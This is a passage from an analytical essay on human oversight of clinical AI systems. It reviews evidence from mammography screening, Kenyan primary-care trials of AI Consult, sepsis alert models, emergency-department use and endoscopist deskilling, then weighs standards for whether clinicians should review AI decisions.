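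Breast screening has the same weakness. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* found that fewer than half of interval cancers had received the system's top score of 10. A rule that reserves extra attention for a score of 10 would therefore give no extra attention to most interval cancers, although some may not have been visible at the time. The study also found that a software update raised the share of screen-detected cancers scoring 10 from 87.1% to 93.5%. A screening programme that installs such an update and leaves its threshold at 10 changes which cases get extra attention, perhaps unintentionally.

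Random checks catch common errors better than rare ones. If radiologists had read only a tenth of the mammograms that Vara tagged as normal, they would have found about 2 of the 20 cancers, too few to reveal whether the tag was becoming less reliable. Following patients over time works better for rare errors. The MASAI researchers could count interval cancers because Sweden records cancer diagnoses and they waited two years. A programme without such follow-up has less reason to leave cases unread, even if its system looks good at first.

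Selective review also changes which cases clinicians see. Decision2Care was confident in 130 of 148 appendicitis cases and right in all 130, so a doctor who reviewed only its uncertain cases would have seen 18 patients with appendicitis, none of them typical. She might become less skilled at recognising the ordinary form of the disease, and might also start to expect problems in every case and override more of the system's correct answers.

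Hernström and colleagues see an advantage in such expectations. They wanted radiologists to know when cancer was likely, so that they would search harder in high-risk images and raise fewer false alarms in low-risk ones. That seems reasonable when the score is right, but it makes radiologists more likely to miss a cancer with a low score. Mixing some ordinary cases into the reviewer's list would help her keep a sense of what normal looks like and let the hospital measure her performance on them, but it would take up some of the time that routing saved.

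## Oversight in routine care

Apart from the breast screening studies, most of the evidence so far comes from clinicians who worked through prepared cases without interruption and never used the system again. Clinicians in routine care use the same system for months, often in a hurry, on patients whose correct diagnosis nobody yet knows. Some of the best evidence on oversight under those conditions comes from a chain of clinics in Kenya.

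### A safety check in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Penda's system, AI Consult, reverses the usual order. The clinical officer decides first, and a language model (GPT-4o) checks the record each time she completes a part of it, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice she can open. A red pop-up marks a possible danger, which she must acknowledge before continuing. She can then change her decision or keep it.

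An earlier version ran only when the clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. Penda's staff reviewed 100 of its responses and found none harmful, but they saw many cases where clinicians had ignored correct and useful advice.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied the automatic version. From January to April 2025, a randomly chosen half of the clinical officers at each of 15 clinics saw the alerts, while the software ran silently for the other half. The study covered 20,589 visits with alerts and 18,990 without. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had seen alerts, looked for errors in the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with alerts made fewer errors, especially after the first month:

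| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in the next seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% (5 to 27) | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Choice of tests | 14% (3 to 24) | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 6% (−6 to 17) | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 4% (−3 to 11) | 13% (7 to 18) |

The later figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. Even with the alerts, the panel judged that clinicians made a meaningful treatment error in about half of visits. When two panel members rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than expected by chance. The absolute rates are therefore uncertain, but random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one.

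A more serious concern is that the panel judged care from the records, and clinicians with alerts wrote longer notes. Better notes can make the same care look better, which could explain much of the improvement in history-taking but is a less convincing explanation for the drop in wrong prescriptions. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

### Getting clinicians to act on alerts

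In the first month, Penda's managers noticed that clinicians were often leaving red alerts unresolved. They tracked this with a "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the final check on some part of the record was still red. At the start, the rate was 35% to 40% both for clinicians who could see the alerts and for those who couldn't, so seeing the alerts made little difference to how many problems clinicians resolved.

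Penda then appointed a respected clinician at each clinic to promote the tool, coached people who rarely acted on alerts, and told clinicians how their rates compared with their colleagues'. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians with alerts and stayed at 40% among those without them.

Korom and colleagues credit this active rollout with making the tool more effective. They are probably right in part, but the coaching was not randomized, Penda also made the software faster during the first month, and red alerts had not been reliably visible at the start. The confidence intervals for the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors are also wide enough that the increase in those reductions between the two periods could be due to chance.

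Patients did not report a clear benefit. In follow-up calls about a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the alert group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. The difference could be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered the call. Patients' behavior after a visit may also be a poor guide to the quality of care. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care outside Penda than those who had not (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicines they wanted.

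Penda's safety reports included one death in each group after AI Consult had raised red alerts. One patient was in the group whose clinicians could not see the alerts. The other, an infant with low oxygen, was in the group whose clinicians could, but it is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because the death happened early in the first month. Reviewers found no case in which the system's advice caused harm.

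### The randomised trial that followed

Four days after that study ended, a team that included some of the same researchers began a trial with patient outcomes as its main measure. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not.

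The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult, but after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were lower (odds ratio 0.77, interval 0.55 to 1.08). The raw and adjusted results probably differ because the two groups had different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the others. Adjusting is appropriate if some clinics see sicker patients, but the apparent benefit depends on it. The best estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more.

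Expert reviewers also rated the clinicians' records, and the odds that they considered the diagnosis or the treatment plan appropriate were about 1.7 times as high with AI Consult. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) emphasises this result in its title. But more specific measures, such as correct use of antibiotics and treatment of high blood pressure, did not improve. The reviewers were also reading records that the AI had helped to shape, so the trial is stronger evidence of better records than of better decisions.

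It isn't surprising that better decisions would have little effect on this outcome, since treatment failed for only about one patient in 50 and most minor illnesses get better whatever the clinician does. Some benefits would also take longer than 14 days to appear. A clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had helped her find a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. If she had, the child might still have seemed well two weeks later and been counted as a success. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

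The trial team added no incentives for clinicians to use the tool, so the trial's result may be closer to what a clinic would get by installing the software and letting clinicians decide how to use it. Neither study had an AI-alone arm, so they test augmentation but not complementarity.

### What happened to red alerts

Agweyu and colleagues asked an expert panel to review 1,000 red alerts from the trial. Theirs is one of the few studies in routine care to check both the advice and the clinician's response. The panel considered the advice fully or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573, and not at all in 232.

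The panel judged 284 of the clinicians' responses justified and 716 unjustified. Only 232 responses were outright overrides, so at least 484 of the unjustified responses came from clinicians who had followed at least part of the advice. A clinic that counted only outright overrides would miss most of the unjustified responses. These totals don't show what share of the outright overrides was justified.

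The panel may also have judged the clinicians too harshly, because it saw only the records. A clinician who saw the patient might have known that he couldn't afford a test or had refused it. Ignoring an alert can be good oversight. In the survey by Korom and colleagues, one clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down.

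Too many such alerts cause alert fatigue, in which clinicians stop paying attention to them because so many need no action. In early tests, AI Consult raised a red alert whenever the patient's history was incomplete. These alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required too drastic a change in how Penda's clinicians record histories, so Penda made the rule more lenient.

A more lenient rule leaves more errors unflagged. Physicians reviewing the records found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the final treatment check was red and 34% of those where it was green, so a green result does not prove that the clinician's plan is sound.

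### Two sepsis warning systems

Hospitals have longer experience with alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which early treatment can save lives. TREWS, a system developed at Johns Hopkins University, alerts clinicians to patients who may have sepsis and prompts them to confirm or reject the alert. In a prospective study at five hospitals, Adams and colleagues (2022) studied patients with sepsis whose alert came before any antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours.

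Clinicians' judgement added information to the TREWS alerts. About 27% of the patients whose alerts they evaluated had sepsis, compared with about 51% of those whose alerts they confirmed. But they did not confirm the alert for 29% of the evaluated patients who had sepsis.

The lower mortality doesn't prove that prompt confirmation saved lives. Sepsis is easier to recognise in some patients than in others, and the harder cases may be more likely to die for other reasons, such as a second serious illness. Here is an invented example in which confirmation has no effect at all on survival:

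| | Patients | Confirmed promptly | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sepsis | 600 | 480 (80%) | 10% |
| Unclear sepsis | 400 | 120 (30%) | 20% |

Among the 600 patients with prompt confirmation, 72 die (12%). Among the other 400, 68 die (17%). Confirmation appears to lower mortality by 5 points only because clinicians confirm more of the clear cases. Researchers can adjust for this if the record shows which cases were unclear, but it often doesn't. Staffing could bias the comparison in the same way, since a ward with enough nurses will probably answer alerts faster and give better care.

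Randomly choosing which patients' alerts to display would test the effect of the alerts, but not of doctors confirming them. To test confirmation, a hospital could display every alert and have a nurse phone the doctor about a randomly chosen subset to ask for a prompt decision. If the patients in that subset did better, faster review would be the likely reason.

Hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone outside Epic had tested it well. Epic, which makes many US hospitals' record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals used it. One external validation, which Sánchez reviews, found an AUC of only 0.63, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites results from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The model's inputs included whether the patient was receiving antibiotics, so it sometimes warned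 clinicians about an infection they were already treating.

Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it outperformed the first version everywhere. Wong and colleagues then set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. Their rates give roughly these results per 1,000 visits:

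| | Sepsis cases | Caught | False alarms | Threshold score | Typical lead over clinicians, when right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 41 | 25 | 163 | 14 | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon | 64 | 38 | 112 | 29 | 3.4 hours |
| Emory | 35 | 21 | 60 | 37 | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 18 | 11 | 40 | 35 | 3.2 hours |

The thresholds differ so much that one hospital can't safely copy another's. The figures also leave out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available, who made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases. The lead times suggest that the alerts could help, but the study did not measure whether clinicians acted on them or whether patients benefited.

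An override rate means little until someone has checked how often the alerts are right, because the same rate can be sensible in one place and dangerous in another. A nurse at Michigan who dismissed every flagged patient would be right 87% of the time, although she would miss every case the model had caught, whereas a clinician at Penda who dismissed every red alert would nearly always be rejecting sound advice.

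More accurate software doesn't reach every hospital at once. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, but more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### When clinicians stop opening the system

Some systems are useful only if the clinician chooses to open them. SHAKED, which is built on several language models, suggests diagnoses and treatments to emergency doctors. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week trial with 1,138 patients in two parallel emergency units, only one of which had the system. Reviewers considered 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but doctors' use of SHAKED fell from 68% to 30% of opportunities over the study.

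Doctors also used the system less as each shift went on. Every additional hour at work lowered the odds that a doctor would open it by 28% (interval 17% to 38%). At that rate, a doctor who opened it for 68% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 36% after four hours and 13% after eight.

Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue. That is plausible, but doctors late in a shift may also have more patients waiting, or mostly be seeing people whose diagnosis is already settled. Fatigue within a shift can't easily explain a decline from one week to the next, which looks more like novelty wearing off or doctors deciding that the system wasn't worth the time. Doctors were much more likely to use it for radiology consultations, which suggests that they were choosing to use it where it helped.

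Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. The developers had earlier said that SHAKED cut the time needed to admit patients at Rambam hospital in Haifa by an hour and the wait for specialists by 25 minutes (Technion UK, 2026). Length of stay is a different measure, so the trial doesn't directly contradict these figures, but a comparison with a parallel unit is better evidence than a developer's estimate.

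A doctor who doesn't open SHAKED works without its help. The same decline in how often she checks the system would be more dangerous if it acted first and she had to catch its errors. A hospital that tested such an arrangement only in its first week, or only in the morning, could greatly overestimate how often she corrects those errors.

### Loss of skill

Clinicians who use a system for a long time may also become worse at working without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), whose study Sánchez reviews, compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish endoscopy centres introduced software for spotting polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5).

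That is a large drop for three months, but the study can't establish that AI caused it. The patients, the workload or the time available for each examination may also have changed. Sánchez therefore classes the result as a signal that better-designed studies need to confirm. A stronger study would introduce the software at randomly chosen centres and measure unassisted detection over the same months at centres with and without it.

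Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost any skill. A doctor used to having software mark polyps may search less carefully when it is off, and might recover within days of working without it. Lost skill would take longer to regain. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations, which need different remedies.

The software could still be worthwhile for patients overall. In the two randomised trials described earlier, it raised detection by about 9 and 14 points while it was on. If detection fell by 6 points whenever it was off, patients would gain on balance as long as doctors used it in more than about 30% to 40% of colonoscopies. This calculation is rough because the figures come from different countries and many of the extra adenomas were small.

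Penda's clinicians seem to have changed in the opposite direction. The share of visits in which the AI rated at least one part of the record red on its first check fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the alerts, but stayed at 45% to 50% among the others. Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning. Clinicians had to commit to a decision before the AI commented on it, which may be better for learning than seeing the answer marked on a screen from the start. But they may also have learned to write notes that avoided red ratings. To tell the difference, Penda could switch the alerts off for a few weeks and have physicians rate the clinicians' decisions.

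### How far a hospital can rely on vigilance

Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter argue that clinicians' vigilance is a weak safeguard against AI errors. Much of the evidence from routine care supports them. Clinicians at Penda left many well-founded alerts unresolved until managers intervened, and emergency doctors used SHAKED less the longer they had been at work. Together, these studies show that attention to an AI's output varies with the time of day and with management, though neither tested whether clinicians catch an AI's mistakes.

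Direct tests of whether clinicians catch AI errors still come mostly from simulations. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) cites a simulation in which junior clinicians noticed only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information written by GPT-4o, and did no better when the stakes were higher. Experienced doctors might notice more of the false statements.

Ashoo also points out that checking an answer properly can take as much work as producing it. A doctor can quickly confirm that a cited study exists. It takes longer to check that the AI has interpreted the study correctly, and longer still to decide whether several studies together support the advice for a particular patient. If she does all of this, the AI saves her little time, so she can only save more by trusting parts of its answer without checking them.

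This argument applies less when checking is easy. A clinician can see at once whether an infant's oxygen level is low. The TREWS results also show that clinicians can tell many true alarms from false ones. Vigilance is most likely to fail when errors are rare, plausible and slow to check, so hospitals most need other safeguards against those errors.

### Measures a hospital can take

Each of the following measures responds to a problem that the studies above found, but there is little evidence on how well any of them works with AI systems.

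The simplest option is to give clinicians protected time for review. In the study by Korom and colleagues, the typical visit took 16.4 minutes with alerts and 13.0 minutes without them. Penda's clinics see more than 1,000 patients a day, so the difference would add up to about 57 hours of clinicians' time daily. In the later trial, however, the typical consultation took 11 minutes in both groups. A clinic should therefore measure the extra time before it plans its staffing. Clinicians who don't have enough time for review will probably read fewer alerts.

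A second measure is to audit clinicians by showing them advice known to be wrong. Airports do something similar when they insert images of weapons into the X-rays that security staff check. A hospital can't safely leave planted errors in a real patient's record, but it can mix old cases with known answers into a reviewer's list, with wrong advice for some and right advice for others. By the earlier estimate, measuring *c* takes about 90 wrong recommendations, so an audit that includes three per person could measure it for a department of 30 but not for any one clinician.

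Hospitals can also track *c* and *h* in routine work. Penda's left-in-red rate is quick to calculate because the software produces it, but it measures whether clinicians complied with the AI, not whether they were right. Managers who reward a low rate encourage clinicians to follow bad alerts along with good ones. The trial's expert review is closer to what a hospital needs because it separates sound alerts from bad ones. Its 918 sound alerts are enough to estimate, to within about 3 percentage points, how often clinicians reject good advice, but its 42 bad ones would give the correction rate only to within about 15 points.

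Reviewing 1,000 alerts at five minutes each would take 83 hours, so most hospitals would have to spread the work over a year or use smaller samples. They should include some cases in which the system raised no alert, since reviewing alerts alone would not reveal the errors it misses. For comparison, they could also run the system silently for a random group of clinicians, as Penda did. Hospitals need to repeat these checks after each software update and compare results from the start and end of shifts.

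The last measure is regular practice without the system. Practising on real patients means withholding help that may benefit them, so stored images or videos are better where they resemble the real task. How much practice clinicians need is unknown. The Polish endoscopists still did some colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced, and detection fell in those examinations. If the software was responsible, occasional unassisted work was not enough to prevent the decline. Practice might work better if doctors learned afterwards which polyps they had missed, which is possible with stored videos.

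## Which standard of decision patients are owed

A hospital that measures how often its clinicians correct the system's errors and how often they wrongly override it may find that their review makes decisions less accurate. Whether it should then stop requiring review depends on what it owes its patients. It may owe them only a certain level of accuracy, or it may also owe them something else, such as a person who takes responsibility for the decision.

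### Four standards applied to one case

Suppose a system decides which patients need a scan, and is right in 95 of 100 cases when nobody reviews its decisions. Clinicians who see its recommendations and make the final decision are right in 92, and unaided clinicians in 85. Four standards give different verdicts on these arrangements:

| Standard | Unaided clinician (85) | Assisted clinician (92) | AI alone (95) |
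|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than an unaided clinician | Meets it | Meets it | Meets it |
| As good as an assisted clinician | Fails | Meets it | Meets it |
| The best arrangement reasonably available | Fails | Fails | Meets it |
| A decision for which a human answers | Meets it | Meets it | Fails, unless someone can answer for it without reviewing each case |

The unaided-clinician standard prevents new software from making care worse, but it requires little more. It would let the hospital use a system that is right in 86 cases even though assisted clinicians would be right in 92.

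People who defend clinician review on safety grounds might prefer the assisted clinician as the benchmark. Here, though, AI alone meets that benchmark, getting three more cases right than assisted clinicians do. The benchmark rules out AI alone only where assisted clinicians are more accurate.

Under the answerability standard, 85 and 92 are equally good, since a human answers for the decision either way. A sensible version would require the most accurate arrangement in which a human answers. That favours the assisted clinician, even though it means three more wrong decisions per 100 patients than using the AI alone. Few people would accept thirty more, so the standard's supporters also have to set a limit.

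### The argument for the best arrangement

The case for the best-arrangement standard, and against compulsory review, has four premises:

1. Hospitals owe patients the best decision process reasonably available.
2. Outcomes for patients determine which process is best.
3. For some tasks, clinician review makes decisions less accurate than the AI's own.
4. Patients have no other claim that outweighs the difference.

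If all four premises are true, and more accurate decisions lead to healthier patients, then nobody should require clinicians to review the AI's decisions in those tasks. The added assumption is needed because premise 2 is about outcomes and premise 3 is about accuracy. Much of the dispute is about whether more accurate decisions do improve patients' health.

The same premises support requiring review where it helps, as it did in three of the seven reading studies that Campagner and colleagues collected. The premises also count against clinicians who prefer to work without AI. In the colonoscopy trials described earlier, doctors found adenomas in more patients when they used the software. If finding adenomas helps patients, a hospital that has the software and lets doctors leave it off gives patients less than it owes them.

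A doctor could fairly object that nobody has shown the extra adenomas would have harmed anyone. The same objection applies to most AI-alone results, which also rest on indirect measures. A doctor who accepts such measures when they favour assisted care can't consistently dismiss them when they favour AI alone.

### A forecast for 2030

Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) made a version of this argument in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion essay published in JAMA in August. They name five tasks at which they think language models already match or outperform physicians: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases. They expect the gap to widen as models improve and physicians lose skills by relying on them. They forecast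 that autonomous AI will probably be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030.

The essay opposes the position of the American Medical Association (AMA) and the American College of Physicians that AI should stay in a supporting role. It also opposes the view of Robert Wachter, a physician who predicts in his book *A Giant Leap* that AI-aided physicians will provide the best care and that AI alone will provide "economy class" care.

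Much of the evidence compares AI alone with unaided physicians. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary for clinicians, reports that Google's AMIE prescribed appropriate treatment in 90% of 159 simulated consultations, compared with 37% for primary care physicians. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes more comparisons. OpenAI's o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, against 15.9% for 20 internists on 302 of them. In a test of 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system solved about four times as many as physicians did, but the physicians had no colleagues, textbooks or internet. In one randomised trial with real patients, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than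 56 days in standard care.

None of these results bears directly on premise 3, which is about assisted clinicians. For that premise, Emanuel and colleagues rely largely on the pooled experiments discussed earlier, in which people with AI usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate than the people. They also mention chess, where an unaided human last beat an unaided computer in 2005, and computers alone had overtaken the best human-computer teams by 2017. This history fits their forecast, but it also suggests that these teams stayed ahead for years after computers had overtaken people. Doctors might likewise continue to improve on an AI for some time after it outperforms them.

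Emanuel and colleagues' choice of studies is open to question. They dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. But as epocrates notes, the favourable results they cite also come from outdated models. This unequal treatment is partly defensible, because if an old model outperformed doctors, a newer one probably would too, whereas an old model's failure to do so is weak evidence about newer ones. That defence applies only to AI working alone, since trials of an old model don't show whether clinicians would improve or worsen a new model's decisions.

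They make an exception for radiology, where they accept that AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. Yet breast screening, a branch of radiology, has some of the best evidence from real patients on how much a programme can reduce clinicians' image reading.

Two of the four authors have a financial interest in autonomous care. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and his father Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* adds that Emanuel, a bioethicist, is a venture partner at an investment firm with healthcare holdings. It quotes a blogger who called the essay "basically an ad in editorial clothing". Prasad, in *JAMA essay argues that AI will be better than docs; Docs upset*, points out that most essays in JAMA come from people who profit from what they recommend. The AMA also has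 an interest, since it represents physicians whose work is at stake. These interests are a good reason to check which studies each side cites, but they don't make any premise false.

### Simulated evidence and real patients

The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, objects that several of the studies are simulations and that some contradict the essay's thesis, according to TecnoAndroid's Italian news report *IA autonoma in medicina*. In *Ezekiel Emanuel*, Southwick (2026) quotes the cardiologist Eric Topol, who similarly says that AI's superiority "remains unproven".

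In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians*, Ranji connects the problem to decades of work on improving the quality of care. He says hospitals repeatedly adopted easy-to-count measures, such as whether doctors followed a guideline, and later found that better scores did not mean healthier patients. He cites the Kenyan trial of AI Consult as a recent example, in which clinicians' records improved but treatment failure did not clearly fall.

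Ranji is right that a better diagnosis on paper may not help anyone. But the Kenyan trial compared clinicians with and without AI, so it gives as much reason to doubt AI-assisted care as to doubt AI alone. His argument supports measuring outcomes for every arrangement, but it doesn't support compulsory review in particular.

Emanuel accepts that few of the studies took place in real clinics. He told Southwick that the lack of rules on approval, liability and payment hinders such studies. He stresses that his forecast is about AI four years ahead. In a later essay, Khosla and a co-author call for experiments with "models that put AI in control". An experiment is much easier to defend than a general policy, because patients can agree to take part and researchers can stop it if patients come to harm.

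Some critics ask for too much, such as the internist who complains in The Blaze's *AI doesn’t know you, but a good physician does* (2026) that none of the studies is a double-blind, placebo-controlled trial with hard clinical endpoints. A placebo for a diagnosis is hard to imagine, but a randomised trial can follow patients' health, as the Kenyan researchers' trial did.

A more specific dispute is whether AI can get the facts it needs from patients. Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, agrees that AI will often outperform doctors when it is given a curated set of facts, and that doctors may then get in its way. But patients often don't know which facts matter. Wachter had cited an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople described a case to it than when it received a clinical vignette.

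Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply, in a response that Wachter published, that the laypeople in that study were relaying someone else's symptoms. One changed "the worst headache of my life" to a "bad headache", which could hide a sign of bleeding in the brain. They argue that a real patient would have described it correctly. The criticism is reasonable, but real patients also forget things and play down their symptoms.

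Emanuel and Baker-Butler also cite AMIE's history-taking, which specialists rated above physicians', but AMIE interviewed actors whose scripts contained the important facts. Their best evidence is the study of virtual urgent-care visits described earlier, because its AI interviewed real patients. They take its result to show that the AI did better than physicians who had its advice, but nobody knows how many of those physicians read the advice.

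Premise 3 could also be true today and false after better training. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) observes that many participants in the studies where AI alone won had never used advanced generative AI. In the hypothetical case, suppose the assisted clinicians correct 20 of the system's 50 errors in 1,000 cases and replace 50 of its right answers with wrong ones. If training reduced the harmful overrides to 15 without affecting the corrections, 955 decisions would be right, compared with 950 for AI alone. A hospital that owes patients the best arrangement reasonably available therefore has to consider improving clinician review as well as removing it. It also has to show that the training works, since the feedback given to the prostate radiologists had little effect.

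### Patients whom the average hides

An AI can be more accurate on average and still serve some patients worse. Here is one way the totals in the hypothetical case could arise, per 1,000 patients:

| | Patients | AI alone right | Assisted clinician right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cases | 900 | 880 | 840 |
| Unusual cases | 100 | 70 | 80 |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 920 |

If the hospital can tell the two groups apart beforehand, it should let the system decide the typical cases and have clinicians review the unusual ones. This gives 960 correct decisions, more than using either arrangement for every patient. The best-arrangement argument still holds, but it now supports dropping review only for the 900 typical patients.

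If the hospital can't tell typical cases from unusual ones, dropping review for everyone produces 40 more correct decisions in typical cases and 10 fewer in unusual ones. A hospital that cares only about the total will accept that. It is harder to accept if the 100 patients with unusual cases belong to a group that already gets worse care, because decisions about them would become less accurate for other patients' benefit.

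Unusual cases are a realistic worry, since Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge studies in which physicians alone matched or beat AI, including on cases with atypical features. Bias against ethnic minorities is another concern, but it isn't automatically a reason to prefer the clinician. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, lists systems that work less well for patients who aren't white, but notes that clinicians have harmful biases too. The hospital therefore has to compare the two arrangements separately for each group. With only 100 patients in the smaller group, it could easily mistake a real 10-point difference for chance.

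### When the right decision depends on the patient

Whyte's best-known reply to Emanuel, quoted in The Medical Republic, is that "medicine is not a collection of tasks". Rajiva Gupta, an internist, makes a more specific case in the Hindustan Times article *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*. He argues that automating diagnosis can't determine whether a patient can afford a treatment, can tolerate it or wants it.

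For *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers on the Use* (2025), Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues interviewed 30 clinicians who look for melanoma, most of whom had used AI tools. Many respected the tools' accuracy but thought the tools lacked context. One dermatologist said that the software analyses an image, while she and her colleagues look at a patient with a hundred lesions and a set of risk factors. Another said that clinicians must also weigh what the patient will accept. Interviews can show how clinicians see their own judgement, but not whether that judgement leads to better decisions.

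These replies cast doubt on premise 2 only if "outcomes" means diagnostic accuracy. Suppose two people each have a mole with a 5% chance of being melanoma. One wants it removed at once, while the other has had six needless biopsies and would rather wait and photograph it. A system could estimate the 5% risk correctly for both and still recommend the wrong thing to one of them. If outcomes include how well care fits what patients want, premise 2 is much easier to accept, but tests of diagnostic accuracy are then weaker evidence of which process is best.

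The five tasks differ in how much the right decision depends on the patient's preferences. Whether a patient has an embolism is a matter of fact, so there is little reason for clinicians to review the AI's answer if their review makes it less accurate. Treatment for a chronic disease depends heavily on what the patient is willing to put up with, so a prescription that follows the guideline may still be wrong for her. Software could ask patients what they want, but until researchers have tested how well it does so, the case for using AI alone is stronger for diagnosis than for treatment.

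Wachter also points to the other work physicians do. He compares them to doormen, whose jobs seemed doomed once buildings had automatic doors. As TecnoAndroid explains, doormen also collect parcels, feed pets and listen to complaints, so luxury buildings still employ them. Physicians likewise deliver bad news and help people choose. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that, unlike keeping a doorman, keeping a less accurate physician in charge of decisions can kill people.

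The comparison with doormen is a good argument for keeping clinicians but a weak one for letting them override diagnoses. A nurse or doctor could explain the result and discuss the options without being able to change what the system found. Prasad makes the related point that the person who comforts a cancer patient doesn't have to be a board-certified oncologist. However, talking to patients and diagnosing them aren't always separate. A clinician talking to a patient may learn something that shows the diagnosis is wrong, and she needs some way to act on it.

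### A human who answers for the decision

Premise 4 is the hardest to assess because it compares accuracy with a different kind of standard. *Beyond the Exam* argues that some clinical decisions must stay under human authority however capable AI becomes. Its central question is whether anyone can hold an AI system accountable as they would a physician, rather than whether the system can perform like one.

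Some patients feel the same way. Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026), in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, surveyed 51 Belgian men with prostate cancer about a tool that would help decide who needs a biopsy. Of these, 45.1% were willing to use it, 45.1% were unsure and 9.8% were unwilling. Among the 28 who were unsure or unwilling, about half were highly concerned about responsibility for errors, and a similar share about losing human contact. In interviews, patients found AI errors less acceptable than physicians' errors, and one insisted on "a physician behind it".

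The survey was small and hypothetical, and described a tool that supports the decision rather than making it. It didn't measure how much accuracy patients would give up to have a physician involved in the decision. A man who wants a doctor involved may assume that doctors improve accuracy, and might change his mind if he learned that they reduce it.

Answering for a decision can mean explaining it to the patient, compensating her if it harms her, or changing the process so that the harm doesn't happen again. None of these strictly requires a clinician to review every case. A hospital could name a physician to explain the system's decisions on request, pay for any harm those decisions cause, and give someone the power to switch the system off.

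A physician who reviews each case can also be answerable in name only. If she can't realistically catch the AI's errors, the patient has someone to blame but little protection. In an interview summarised in Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter recalls the legal scholar Michelle Mello asking whether it is fair to blame a physician for an AI's error when she has learned to trust the AI because it was right many times in a row. One of the Belgian radiologists described similar unease about having final responsibility for software without being able to alter or audit it.

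So the answerability standard gives a strong reason against deploying AI that nobody answers for, and a weaker one for requiring a clinician to review each decision. Review adds a particular person who accepted responsibility before the decision took effect, and some patients may reasonably care about that. In the hypothetical case, it also leads to three more wrong decisions per 100. The harm would be modest if those errors were needless ultrasound scans, but not if they were missed emboli.

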